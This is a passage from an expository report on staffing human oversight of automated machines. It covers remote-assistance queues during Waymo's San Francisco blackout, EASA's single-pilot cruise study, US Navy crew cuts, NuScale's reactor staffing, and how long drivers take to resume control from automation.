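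The basic formula does not cover this way of working because it assumes that the operator helps machines one at a time. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found that operators need group commands to manage large numbers of machines, but that these commands make individual machines harder to observe and direct. This is a serious drawback for anomaly resolution, since a fault often affects just one machine. According to Urban Air Mobility News, a NASA-funded group studying autonomous aircraft concluded that the right ratio of aircraft to operators depends on more than the number of aircraft.

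### When many machines need help at once

Fan-out is calculated from averages, which work reasonably well when machines have unrelated problems at different times, but poorly when one event, such as a storm or a faulty software update, causes the same problem across a fleet.

Suppose 25 operators oversee 1,000 machines, or 40 each. Each machine makes one request an hour, and each request takes an operator one minute. The operators have 1,000 minutes of work an hour and 1,500 minutes in which to do it, so they are busy 67 percent of the time. If something tripled every machine's request rate, they would have 3,000 minutes of work an hour, twice as much as they could do.

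| | Normal | Requests triple |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | 17 | 50 |
| Requests the operators can answer per minute | 25 | 25 |
| Machines per operator allowed by the formula | 60 | 20 |
| Requests waiting after 10 minutes | Almost none | 250 |
| Wait for a new request after 10 minutes | Almost none | 10 minutes |

The queue grows by 25 requests a minute, so a request that arrives after ten minutes has 250 ahead of it and waits another ten minutes. If the surge then ends, the operators can clear only about eight more requests a minute than arrive, so they need another half hour to catch up, forty minutes after the surge began.

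These figures are based on a constant rate of requests. In practice, a stopped machine makes no new requests, so the queue would grow more slowly as it got longer. Even so, it would level off only when about half the fleet had stopped.

Sharing a queue helps when requests happen to arrive close together. If requests arrive at random, operators with 40 machines each are busy 67 percent of the time whether or not they share a queue. A request to a lone operator waits about a minute on average, but when 25 operators share the requests from all 1,000 machines, almost no request has to wait because somebody is nearly always free. A surge that affects the whole fleet removes this advantage because everyone is busy at once. A company whose shared queue has worked well for months may therefore have little idea how it will perform in a crisis.

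How much a wait matters depends on the time until harm in the designer's table of anomalies. Ten minutes may be fine for a machine parked in a depot but not for one stopped at a junction. Suppose that the surge lasts 30 minutes and that no request should wait more than two minutes. The company could have 47 operators instead of 25, improve the automation so that 47 percent of the requests during the surge never reached a person, or take about 470 machines out of service as soon as the surge began. A mixture of these would also work, but the company has to prepare any of them in advance. For example, it cannot train 22 more operators in half an hour.

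Extra operators may add little to a crew's routine output but give it spare capacity. In an experiment by Whetten and colleagues, 48 people searched simulated buildings and their surroundings for bombs and mines, either alone or in pairs. In the version with 14 robots, pairs found an average of 30.5 mines and single operators found 28. The difference was small partly because the remaining mines became harder to find. But each member of a pair answered 42 percent more questions from a simulated commander than a person working alone, reported less mental effort, and controlled over a third fewer robots. The researchers then ran a computer simulation, which suggested that teams with spare capacity can outperform teams working near their limit.

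The participants were novices, and answering questions differs from diagnosing a fault. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a crew by the number of machines each person handles, because that number doesn't measure how much attention each person has left for surprises.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The robotaxi company Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

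Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes wait for a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the resulting backlog left some cars waiting in already congested streets.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Traffic signals began to fail at about noon, and for the first few hours the company saw no notable problems at them. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and tried to park its cars or return them to their depots.

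Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo says the total does not measure its effect on traffic because some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. That is a fair point, but the company treats detailed data on stops as confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many stops the backlog caused or how long they lasted.

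People trying to report stalled cars also had to queue. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. They spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. One stalled car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a street near a fire, and a dispatcher who called about it was still on hold ten minutes later.

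The shortage of remote help created work for dispatchers and firefighters on a day when the city received about 40 percent more emergency calls than usual. The city logged 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The city warns that staff were too busy to record everything and that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage. Its records also complicate Waymo's timeline, because the first firefighters to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 p.m., had to spend time moving a Waymo car that was blocking traffic, well before the surge in requests.

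Earlier, during an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers had called the same hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor.

### Waymo's staffing and its remedy

Two months after the blackout, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. The agents answer requests rather than watch the cars continuously, and a car's software can reject their advice. This ratio may be ample on an ordinary day, especially since some of the cars are presumably off the road at any given time.

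A surge in one city could still overwhelm Waymo's remote agents. If 800 cars each needed one minute of help every ten minutes, they would occupy 80 agents, more than Waymo had on duty worldwide. The request rate is made up, because Waymo has not said how many requests its cars made during the blackout. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo declined at a city hearing in March 2026 to give the ratio of remote operators to its operating fleet or to say when it would have more capacity to respond.

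Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more information about why the signals are dark. Waymo's director of product management told the hearing that in such an outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). An internal alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Waymo has also introduced a system for prioritizing operational problems and given its hotline staff more training.

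Cutting requests is a sensible response to this kind of surge, and probably much cheaper than hiring enough agents for the worst day. It also fits Saketos and colleagues' rule that software should request help less readily as the queue grows. But it removes a human check that Waymo originally introduced out of caution. The effect on safety depends on how often agents stopped a car from making a mistake at a dark signal, which Waymo did not report in its accounts of the blackout.

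The order in which agents answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some of the stalled cars were blocking others. Agents who answer requests in order of arrival may spend time on a car that cannot move until they have freed the one in front. Smith speculated that poor handling of the queue might have made the delays worse than a shortage of agents alone would have. Waymo's later explanation neither confirms nor rules this out.

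Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, was more critical. He told Fortune that the problem seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, because the company could not help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

The city's records support him to some extent. Most reports of stalled cars came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, which suggests that taking cars out of service works slowly. Cars already on the road still have to get somewhere safe and may need help. A company that waits until its agents are overwhelmed therefore waits too long. But suspending service at the first sign of trouble would strand passengers during many small outages that the agents could handle. The growth of the queue might be a better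 trigger. In the invented fleet, operators would see within a minute or two that requests were arriving twice as fast as they could answer them.

Koopman's larger worry is an earthquake, which could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads. He argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that when a company has handled a blackout badly, regulators should demand proof that it can handle an earthquake. Waymo told the commission that the blackout had raised no safety issue that needed addressing in the current proceedings, and that the company has a team of incident managers on duty around the clock. The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet.

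Koopman and the city have the stronger case, because Waymo's remedy deals with a problem the company has already seen. Telling cars that the power is out will not reduce requests about rubble, closed roads or people walking in the street. If an earthquake also brought down the mobile network, the cars could not reach an agent, however many were on duty.

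## Judging whether a crew can be made smaller

A robotaxi company largely decides for itself how many remote agents to employ, but an airline needs a regulator to approve the number of pilots in a cockpit. Regulators generally ask whether a smaller crew would be at least as safe as the present one.

### The equivalence test

EU rules currently require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet and of any other airliner with more than nine passenger seats. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, is working on rules for "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot flies the cruise alone while the other rests. It wants these flights to have "at least an equivalent level of safety" to today's.

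To pass this test, an applicant has to show that a lone pilot can do the normal work, handle failures and stay alert for hours. There must also be a way to detect that the pilot has fallen ill, and a way to catch the mistakes a colleague would have caught. The need to catch mistakes is easy to underrate. Suppose a pilot makes a serious slip on one flight in 1,000 and a colleague catches nine slips out of ten. One slip then goes uncaught every 10,000 flights. Without the colleague, the rate is ten times higher, even if the lone pilot is never tired or overworked.

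The result also depends on which existing crew the smaller one is compared with. Pilots in two-person crews may already nap in their seats for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. The longest flights carry extra pilots so that two can stay at the controls while others sleep. Cutting one of those crews to two people is a bigger change than letting a pilot in a two-person crew nap for longer.

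A regulator must also decide whether a gain in safety in one phase of flight can make up for a loss in another. If a long sleep during cruise made pilots sharper at landing, a flight might be as safe overall despite being riskier in cruise. EASA's definition refers to the "overall" level of safety, which seems to allow this trade, but someone would have to measure both the gain and the loss.

The stakes are higher in large aircraft, which Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, note can carry ten to a hundred times as many passengers as the small aeroplanes that one pilot may fly. They also note that, for any minimum crew, certification already requires the manufacturer to consider each person's workload, whether that person can reach and operate the controls, and what kind of flying the aircraft will do.

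### The European study

EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres to study the idea and published their conclusions in June 2025. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran experiments in two flight simulators. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, then worked through 25 situations, from a routine radio call to a fuel leak, and asked what would change if one pilot were asleep. This is much like filling in the table of anomalies described earlier, but varying the crew.

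In the version studied, the resting pilot could be away for up to 150 minutes, including time to wake up and be briefed. The autopilot had to be on, and the lone pilot had to call the resting pilot back for any failure or difficult decision.

### Failures and decisions with one pilot at the controls

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports on 18 pilots, in nine crews of two, who flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. The captain always had the resting role while the other pilot flew. The captain stayed awake in a briefing room or coffee bar and returned about two minutes after being called, but was not supposed to touch anything or join in decisions until 15 minutes after the call. This delay simulated sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking.

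In the first scenario, a passenger fell ill off Portugal, improved, and then had a heart attack. The aircraft was working normally, so the pilot had to judge when to call the captain. Four pilots called after the first or second message from the cabin, and five waited until a doctor on board asked for an immediate landing. Those who called early tended to have less to do later. But some pilots said they would have waited longer on a real flight, and many worried about waking a captain unnecessarily.

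In the second scenario, one hydraulic system failed about halfway between Scotland and Iceland, and another failed as the captain sat down again. This time the instructions were clear, and every pilot called the captain within about three and a half minutes.

The pilots who had been flying alone rated their mental workload from 0 to 10. The table gives the middle rating of the nine.

| | Until the captain could take part | With both pilots working |
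|---|---|---|
| Sick passenger | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Two hydraulic failures | 7.9 | 6.8 |

Individual ratings varied widely around these averages. During the hydraulic failures, two pilots gave the maximum rating of 10 while in charge alone, and two gave 0. The ratings for the time alone are probably too low, because many captains broke the 15-minute rule. Five of the nine started helping early with the sick passenger and six with the hydraulic failures, often by calculating landing distances.

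The second hydraulic failure triggered an instruction to land as soon as possible, and a captain is responsible for the flight. One pilot kept flying towards Iceland, away from the British airports, while waiting until the captain was allowed to decide. In eight of the 18 runs, the lone pilot chose an airport without waiting, and the crew later changed that choice in four of them. A rule that keeps a half-awake captain from deciding can therefore delay a decision or leave it to one person.

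The pilots' mistakes show why a colleague is useful. One pilot headed for Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed, and realised only when explaining the decision to the captain. Another accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure, and noticed because a second warning sounded. But a captain in a different crew also chose Lisbon at first after returning to the cockpit, so pilots can make this mistake even when they are not alone. Three crews calculated their landing distance without counting on the engines' thrust reversers, which still worked. Their calculations ruled out the nearby airports and pointed to London, about an hour further away. The researchers could not tell whether these crews were being cautious or had overlooked the reversers.

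Some of the experiment's results were also encouraging for manufacturers. All nine pilots carried out the hydraulic checklist correctly on their own, and the displays helped returning captains see what had failed. Captains rated their understanding of the situation higher than the lone pilots rated theirs, although people can overrate their own understanding. The autopilot kept working throughout. Several pilots said the same failures would have been much harder to handle in an older Airbus, so the result depends on the aircraft.

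### Waking, fatigue and boredom

Pilots did sleep in the second experiment, which used an Airbus A320 simulator in Braunschweig. For *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) had hoped to recruit ten crews to fly twice each, but after ten months they had five, each flying once. The pilots were unpaid, had to arrive at 3 a.m., and had slept for about three and a half hours beforehand.

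This time the first officer slept in the cockpit seat while the captain flew. In two crews, the first officer rested for the full two and a half hours. In the other three, air traffic control announced after 67 minutes that the destination had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer. Three minutes later an engine caught fire. The two fully rested crews faced the same fire well after the first officer had woken up.

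| Average time from fire warning | Rest completed (2 crews) | Rest interrupted (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Fire switch pushed | 0.9 min | 1.0 min |
| First extinguisher released | 1.0 min | 1.2 min |
| Second extinguisher released | 1.8 min | 2.0 min |
| Fire warning cleared | 2.3 min | 6.1 min |

The urgent steps took about as long in both groups. Most of the gap in the last row comes from one crew that needed 11 minutes to clear the warning, a step that is not urgent. But one of the three first officers whose rest was interrupted did not feel fit to act, so his captain did both jobs, which took more effort.

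This is weak evidence that waking up is harmless. The sleepers woke from light sleep, in the morning, and had about four minutes before the fire. Waking from deep sleep in the middle of the night would probably be worse. Fischer and colleagues point out that grogginess usually affects accuracy more than speed, and they mainly measured speed. Earlier research suggests the grogginess can last up to 35 minutes.

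Fatigue in the pilot who stayed awake may be the bigger problem. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone. The two who flew the whole period averaged 8 or more on a nine-point sleepiness scale for much of it and reported being bored. Several captains thought they had briefly nodded off. Their workload was low, so a test for overload alone would not have revealed the problem.

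Some of this fatigue came from the experiment itself, because the captains had started in the small hours and could not have coffee or food. No crew flew the same route with both pilots awake, so nobody can say how much being alone added. Sharing a cockpit with someone asleep also contributed. Captains said they moved and talked on the radio less to avoid waking their colleague.

It was also unclear whether the sleepers benefited. The two who had a full rest slept for an average of 99 minutes. Afterwards, one was clearly less tired than his captain, and the other was as tired as his. Sleep may take longer to help than the experiment lasted, but so far there is little evidence to justify accepting a riskier cruise in exchange for a more alert pilot at landing.

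Crews whose rest was interrupted said they found it hard to work as a team again. The first officer had just woken and had missed more than an hour of the flight. One captain deliberately slowed down to give him time, and later wondered whether that had been safe. The two men worked less well together than they might have separately, though neither was unfit to fly in the usual sense. Zon and Roelen suggest a set briefing would help, since the crews in this experiment had no procedure for one.

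### Illness, and the missing colleague

Pilots are rarely incapacitated in flight. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite a rate of about 0.45 medical incapacitations per 10 million flight hours. In the US accident figures they give for 1980 to 1989, the other pilot landed safely in all 51 cases of incapacitation on scheduled airline flights. Charter and similar flying had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. The contrast may be exaggerated, because a charter pilot who felt ill but landed safely might never appear in accident records, but it is still strong evidence that a second pilot saves lives.

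Subtler problems seem far more common. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck estimate from a survey that pilots notice a colleague being subtly incapacitated about twice in every 1,000 flight hours, more than 40,000 times the rate for medical collapse. The two figures are not really comparable, because the survey relied on memory, did not define subtle incapacitation, and probably counted ordinary exhaustion. The survey, described in EASA's report on incapacitation, reached pilots through airlines and unions in late 2023 and drew 6,645 complete responses. Of the 4,161 pilots who named a specific kind of incapacitation or impairment, 39 percent mentioned fatigue and 28 percent stomach illness. These percentages don't measure how often each problem occurs, and pilots worried about fatigue may have been more likely to reply.

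Pilots are good at noticing when a colleague is incapacitated. In a 1971 simulator study that Zon and Roelen cite, they took 90 seconds on average to notice that the other pilot was subtly incapacitated, and at most four minutes. Zon and Roelen found no substitute that does as well. Boeing has a system that raises an alert when nobody has touched certain controls for a set time, but in cruise a healthy pilot may have no reason to touch anything. Airbus once tried a similar monitor on 28 flights, and the researchers concluded that it probably needed to track eye movements as well. Cameras can detect drooping eyelids but may struggle with sunglasses or changing light. Cabin crew who looked in every 15 minutes would find an incapacitated pilot seven or eight minutes late on average. They might also miss subtle signs, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

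Some emergencies leave no time to wake a sleeping pilot. After a sudden loss of pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The researchers doubt that a sleeping pilot could wake up, understand what is happening and put on a mask in that time. The aircraft would therefore have to descend by itself, as some already can. It would also have to handle an engine fire alone if the pilot on duty were incapacitated, because shutting down the wrong engine is irreversible.

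Toilet breaks are another obstacle. The lone pilot has to stay strapped in for the whole period, but healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours. A pilot who cannot wait leaves a colleague who may be barely awake in charge of the aircraft. Pilots in the A320 experiment thought this might be harder to cope with than fatigue.

### What the study concluded

Zon and Roelen concluded that "an equivalent level of safety" between the two ways of flying "can currently not be demonstrated". The main gaps were in detecting incapacitation, replacing the cross-check and coping with sleep inertia.

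This does not show that the idea is unsafe. The experiments involved 14 crews, too few to estimate how often anything would go wrong, and included no direct comparison with ordinary two-pilot crews. The manufacturers told the researchers that future aircraft would monitor the pilot and support briefings but withheld the details, so Zon and Roelen could not judge whether those systems would work. The study is therefore a fair assessment of present cockpits but provides much less evidence about future ones. Even so, the applicant has to prove equivalence, and a regulator cannot give credit for systems that have not been described to it.

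Between 2019 and 2022, Airbus and Dassault asked EASA to approve this kind of flying. According to Travel Tomorrow, Airbus argues that its new technology would let crews "better organise their presence in the cockpit" during cruise. Parts of its case are solid. Airbus already offers automatic emergency descents and an autopilot that steers away from other aircraft on a collision course. Pilots' workload in cruise is usually low, and current rules already let one of them nap.

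Zon and Roelen found that reducing the crew would save little money unless regulators also let two pilots fly for longer, and they saw no sign of such a change. If regulators did allow it, calling a resting colleague back early could cut short the rest that made the flight legal and force a landing short of the destination. Pilots would then have a strong reason not to call, but the safety case assumes they will be willing to.

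The subject is politically charged. Ferraiuolo (2025) reports in *Final report on stakeholder engagement* that the project consulted Airbus, Dassault, Embraer and the main pilots' federations, but EASA kept it out of public conferences because the topic was so sensitive. This may also have made it harder to recruit pilots.

Manufacturers had hoped to start reduced-crew operations in 2027 or 2028. In January 2025 EASA moved its decision from 2027 to 2030, as Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. It now wants a "smart cockpit" first, which would monitor the crew's alertness and help more with workload. Gilbert, in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*, notes that this technology will have to be proven in normal two-pilot flying. That order is sensible because a monitor that misses a drowsy pilot does little harm while there is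 another pilot in the cockpit.

### Smaller crews in the US Navy

Between 2003 and 2012, the US Navy cut the crews of many ships under a policy called "optimal manning", and learned the effects afterwards. Much of what the public knows comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

In May 2017 the GAO reported that the Navy had not properly measured the work its crews had to do. The Navy assumed sailors would be on duty about 80 hours a week at sea, but its own 2014 study had found them on duty for 108. The GAO also found that the total cost of running the ships and the maintenance backlog grew during the years of smaller crews, and kept growing for most types of ship afterwards. A smaller crew saves on pay immediately, but the cost of repairing rust and worn pumps comes later.

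Smaller crews were only one possible cause of the rise in costs. Officials also blamed longer deployments. In the same period, the Navy cut maintenance staff on shore and replaced some classroom training with computer courses, and its ships got older. The GAO's figures show that costs rose along with these changes, but not how much of the increase came from crew size.

The littoral combat ship is a closer parallel to the airliner, because the Navy designed it from the start for a small crew. The Navy planned a core crew of 40, with contractors on shore doing much of the maintenance. When the first of these ships went to Singapore in 2013, the Navy raised the core crew to 50. The GAO reported the next year that sailors still slept only about six hours a day, against a Navy standard of eight. In 2016 the Navy decided on crews of 70, including the specialists who run the ship's weapons and sensors.

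In the summer of 2017, the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a merchant ship near Japan, killing seven sailors, and the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another near Singapore, killing ten. The official findings are more complicated than the common explanation that small crews caused the accidents.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that the Fitzgerald's bridge team had failed to give way early enough. It listed poor communication on board, poor route planning, and weak Navy oversight of scheduling, training and fatigue among the contributing factors. For the McCain, it blamed a lack of oversight that had left the crew badly trained and without adequate procedures. Its sailors had unknowingly moved steering control from one console to another and thought the steering had failed.

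Neither finding lists crew size as the probable cause. Having too few sailors could well have made fatigue worse and left less time for training, and the GAO told Congress that September that the earlier cuts might be creating safety risks. But 37 percent of the training certificates for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by that June, and the McCain had enough people on the bridge but too few who understood the controls. Larger crews with the same schedule and training might still have had the accidents.

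The stronger evidence concerns workload and repairs. In 2021 the GAO found that ships were sailing with about 15 percent fewer enlisted sailors than they needed according to the Navy's own studies, and that crews were still not getting enough sleep. In September 2024 it reported that the Navy was nearly 14,000 enlisted sailors short across its carriers, surface ships and attack submarines. In its survey, 63 percent of executive officers, the second-in-command on each ship, said that a lack of people made it at least moderately difficult to finish repairs at sea. These are opinions, but the officers see which repairs are left undone. The "optimal manning" policy had ended more than a decade earlier, which suggests that a crew is hard to restore once the jobs and the recruits have gone.

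### Several reactors in one control room

A nuclear regulator approved a smaller crew for a plant designed by the US company NuScale, with up to 12 small reactors run from one control room. The standard US staffing rule did not cover this design because it applies to no more than two reactors per control room. Scaling the rule in proportion to the number of reactors would have required a large number of operators.

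NuScale instead analysed what the operators would have to do and tested crews in a control room simulator, including on simultaneous problems at several reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed the method and results and accepted a crew of six licensed operators for 12 reactors. NuScale later repeated the analysis and tests with smaller crews. In 2021 the NRC accepted three operators and agreed that the plant did not need the extra engineer whom US plants had put on each shift since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

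The approval of three people for 12 reactors, a fan-out of four, depended mostly on the reactors themselves and not on a formula. NuScale designed them to shut down and cool themselves after the accidents that regulators require designers to plan for, with no operator action, outside power or added water. If an operator is slow to notice a problem, there is therefore a good chance that the reactor is already safe.

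The evidence has limits. The company that wanted the smaller crew designed the control room and ran the tests, though the regulator checked them. Operators in a simulator expect trouble, so they may be more alert than a real crew that has gone months without any. When the NRC approved a newer NuScale design with six larger reactors in May 2025, no NuScale plant had been built in the United States, so nobody knew how such a crew would perform after years of routine operation.

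### Why the answers differ

| | Airliner in cruise | US Navy ships | NuScale reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed or actual change | One pilot at the controls instead of two | Fewer sailors per ship | Three operators for 12 reactors |
| What takes over the work | Autopilot and systems still in development | Often nothing; sometimes contractors on shore | Reactors that cool themselves |
| When people tested it | Before approval | Mostly afterwards | Before approval |
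| Main evidence | 14 crews in simulators, and a survey | Years of service, with many causes mixed together | Crews in a simulator |
| Result | Equivalence not shown | Long hours and unfinished repairs | Approved |

The outcomes of these three cases depended on how soon someone had to act, and the number of people removed explains little. NuScale's plan made the largest cut relative to the old rule, but it passed because the reactor's operators have time to respond. A sleeping pilot would have only seconds if the aircraft lost pressure. Airbus might therefore get further by reducing the aircraft's need for urgent help than by finding better ways to wake the pilot.

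The Navy's experience should worry the other two, because its most solid findings would not have come out of a simulator. A session of a few hours can show whether a crew copes with a fire or a burst pipe, but not whether maintenance will fall behind, the crew will go months with too little sleep, or junior staff will never learn the job because nobody senior has time to teach them. Pilots in the A320 experiment also raised the concern about training, since a first officer learns a good deal when the captain is awake and flying alongside.

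A regulator could therefore reasonably approve a smaller crew on simulator evidence, but only for a limited period, and require records of sleep, overtime and postponed repairs from the first day. The operator should also keep enough trained people to return to the old crew size, so that the reduction can still be reversed if problems appear.

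## Handing a problem to a person in time

Three operators can supervise NuScale's 12 reactors largely because the reactors stay safe until an operator responds. Most machines stay safe only briefly without help, so when one escalates a problem (passes it to a person), the person has to act before the problem causes harm.

### The time budget

An escalated problem may wait in a queue until somebody is free. The network then carries the request to that person, who has to notice it, understand the situation, decide what to do and act. The table gives invented times for each stage in a case where a machine has 60 seconds until harm occurs.

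| Stage | Short queue | Long queue |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | 15 s | 30 s |
| Transmission, both ways | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Noticing | 5 s | 5 s |
| Understanding | 15 s | 15 s |
| Deciding | 10 s | 10 s |
| Acting | 5 s | 5 s |
| Total | 50.5 s | 65.5 s |

The person finishes 9.5 seconds early with the short queue and 5.5 seconds late with the long one. The person can finish in time only if the queue is at most 24.5 seconds. If the software can predict a longer wait, it should not rely on an answer. It needs a safe default, an action it can take by itself to avoid the harm.

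The default also takes time, so the deadline for an answer is the time until harm minus the time the default takes. If the machine needs 20 seconds to pull over, it can wait only 40 seconds for an answer, and even the short queue is too long. A vehicle can sometimes extend this deadline by slowing down while it waits.

A faster network would save at most half a second here, while a display that halved the time needed to understand the problem would save 7.5 seconds.

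### How long drivers take to resume control

Most of the evidence on handovers comes from cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle. Takeover time is usually measured from the car's request, or from the appearance of a hazard, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different conditions, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had a mean of 2.72 seconds.

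The median was probably about 2.4 seconds, because the mean was about 12 percent higher than the median in studies that reported both. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds describes how much the averages varied between conditions, not how much individual drivers varied.

The researchers also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which gives better evidence of what makes drivers slower or faster.

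| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Visual task, hands free | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Audible request instead of a visual one | −1.41 s |

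The figures for closed eyes, traffic and audible requests each come from five or fewer studies. Age made no consistent difference.

The first row shows that drivers take longer to respond when they have more time. They check their mirrors or adjust their seats before taking over, so a slow response can be a careful one, while a fast response may mean that the driver had to brake or swerve in a hurry. The effect of practice is more worrying, because most of the studies tested each person more than once. A driver who has to take over only once a year will probably be slower than these averages.

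Nearly all the studies used simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, which took an average of only 1.14 seconds. Those drivers were probably trained staff who were watching the road, so the average is of little use for estimating how quickly someone reading a book would take over.

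### Why slow responses matter more than the average

A time budget based on the average response is too short for people who are much slower than average. Liang and colleagues list an experiment in which younger drivers who had been reading took an average of 3.61 seconds to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, which is common for response times, half the drivers would respond within 3.2 seconds. But one in 20 would need more than 7 seconds, a time budget that researchers often test, and one in 100 would need more than 9.6. These drivers had no urgent reason to hurry, so fewer would be this slow in an emergency.

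Drivers can be very slow to take back control from an automated car. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing was wrong. Some had been reading a newspaper, which made their responses slower and more variable. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds (University of Southampton, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 2017). At the simulated speed of 70 mph, a car travels half a mile in 25.7 seconds.

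A person can also respond quickly to a request but be slow to regain control. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took 3.1 seconds on average to respond to a request, and never more than 5.6. After pressing the button to take over, they needed another 3.9 seconds on average to regain control of the vehicle, and in one case 21.2 seconds. Timing only the button press would have missed most of the variation.

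Averages also leave out drivers who never respond, so Zhang and colleagues warn that published means are too low. They add that crashes may come from extremely rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, so their data cannot show what time budget would be safe. The same problem arises on an airliner whose only other pilot is asleep.

Liang and colleagues propose setting the time budget for each handover by predicting how long the driver will take and adding a buffer. In the studies they compared, researchers recommended budgets about 6 seconds longer than the average takeover time, a margin more than twice the takeover time itself. But a buffer can also be too long, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. The car can offer a longer budget only by detecting the problem sooner, so better sensors are at least as useful as better predictions.

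Danger can continue to grow after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied real-road recordings of driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. They measured time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 percent of these cases, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

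The budget therefore has to cover the time until the person's action takes effect. The drivers did not necessarily make things worse, because the gap was already closing and nobody knows what the system would have done next. They were supposed to be watching the road, and many took over on their own initiative. A person who has just looked up from a screen would have more to catch up on.

### Remote help is slow because people are slow

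In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about the people who advise their automated vehicles remotely. He asked for the average and worst-case time between a vehicle's request and the moment a person began to deal with it. Most of the companies that gave figures reported only the connection delay. The table shows the one-way delays listed in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Senator Markey's office.

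| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms | Not reported |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 ms | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not reported |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not reported | Not reported |

The senator's office argues that these differences expose serious risks. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. But at most of these companies the remote staff only give advice, and the office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what delay would be dangerous when giving advice.

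People usually add far more delay than the network. In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml had 18 novices answer requests based on videos of six real traffic situations. Depending on the method, they labelled an obstacle, drew a path around it or marked points along a path. On average, they took 28 seconds with labels, 34 with a drawn path and 36 with points, measured from accepting a request to submitting an answer. The differences between methods could have been due to chance. Even the shortest average was more than 50 times as long as a round trip on Waymo's overseas connection.

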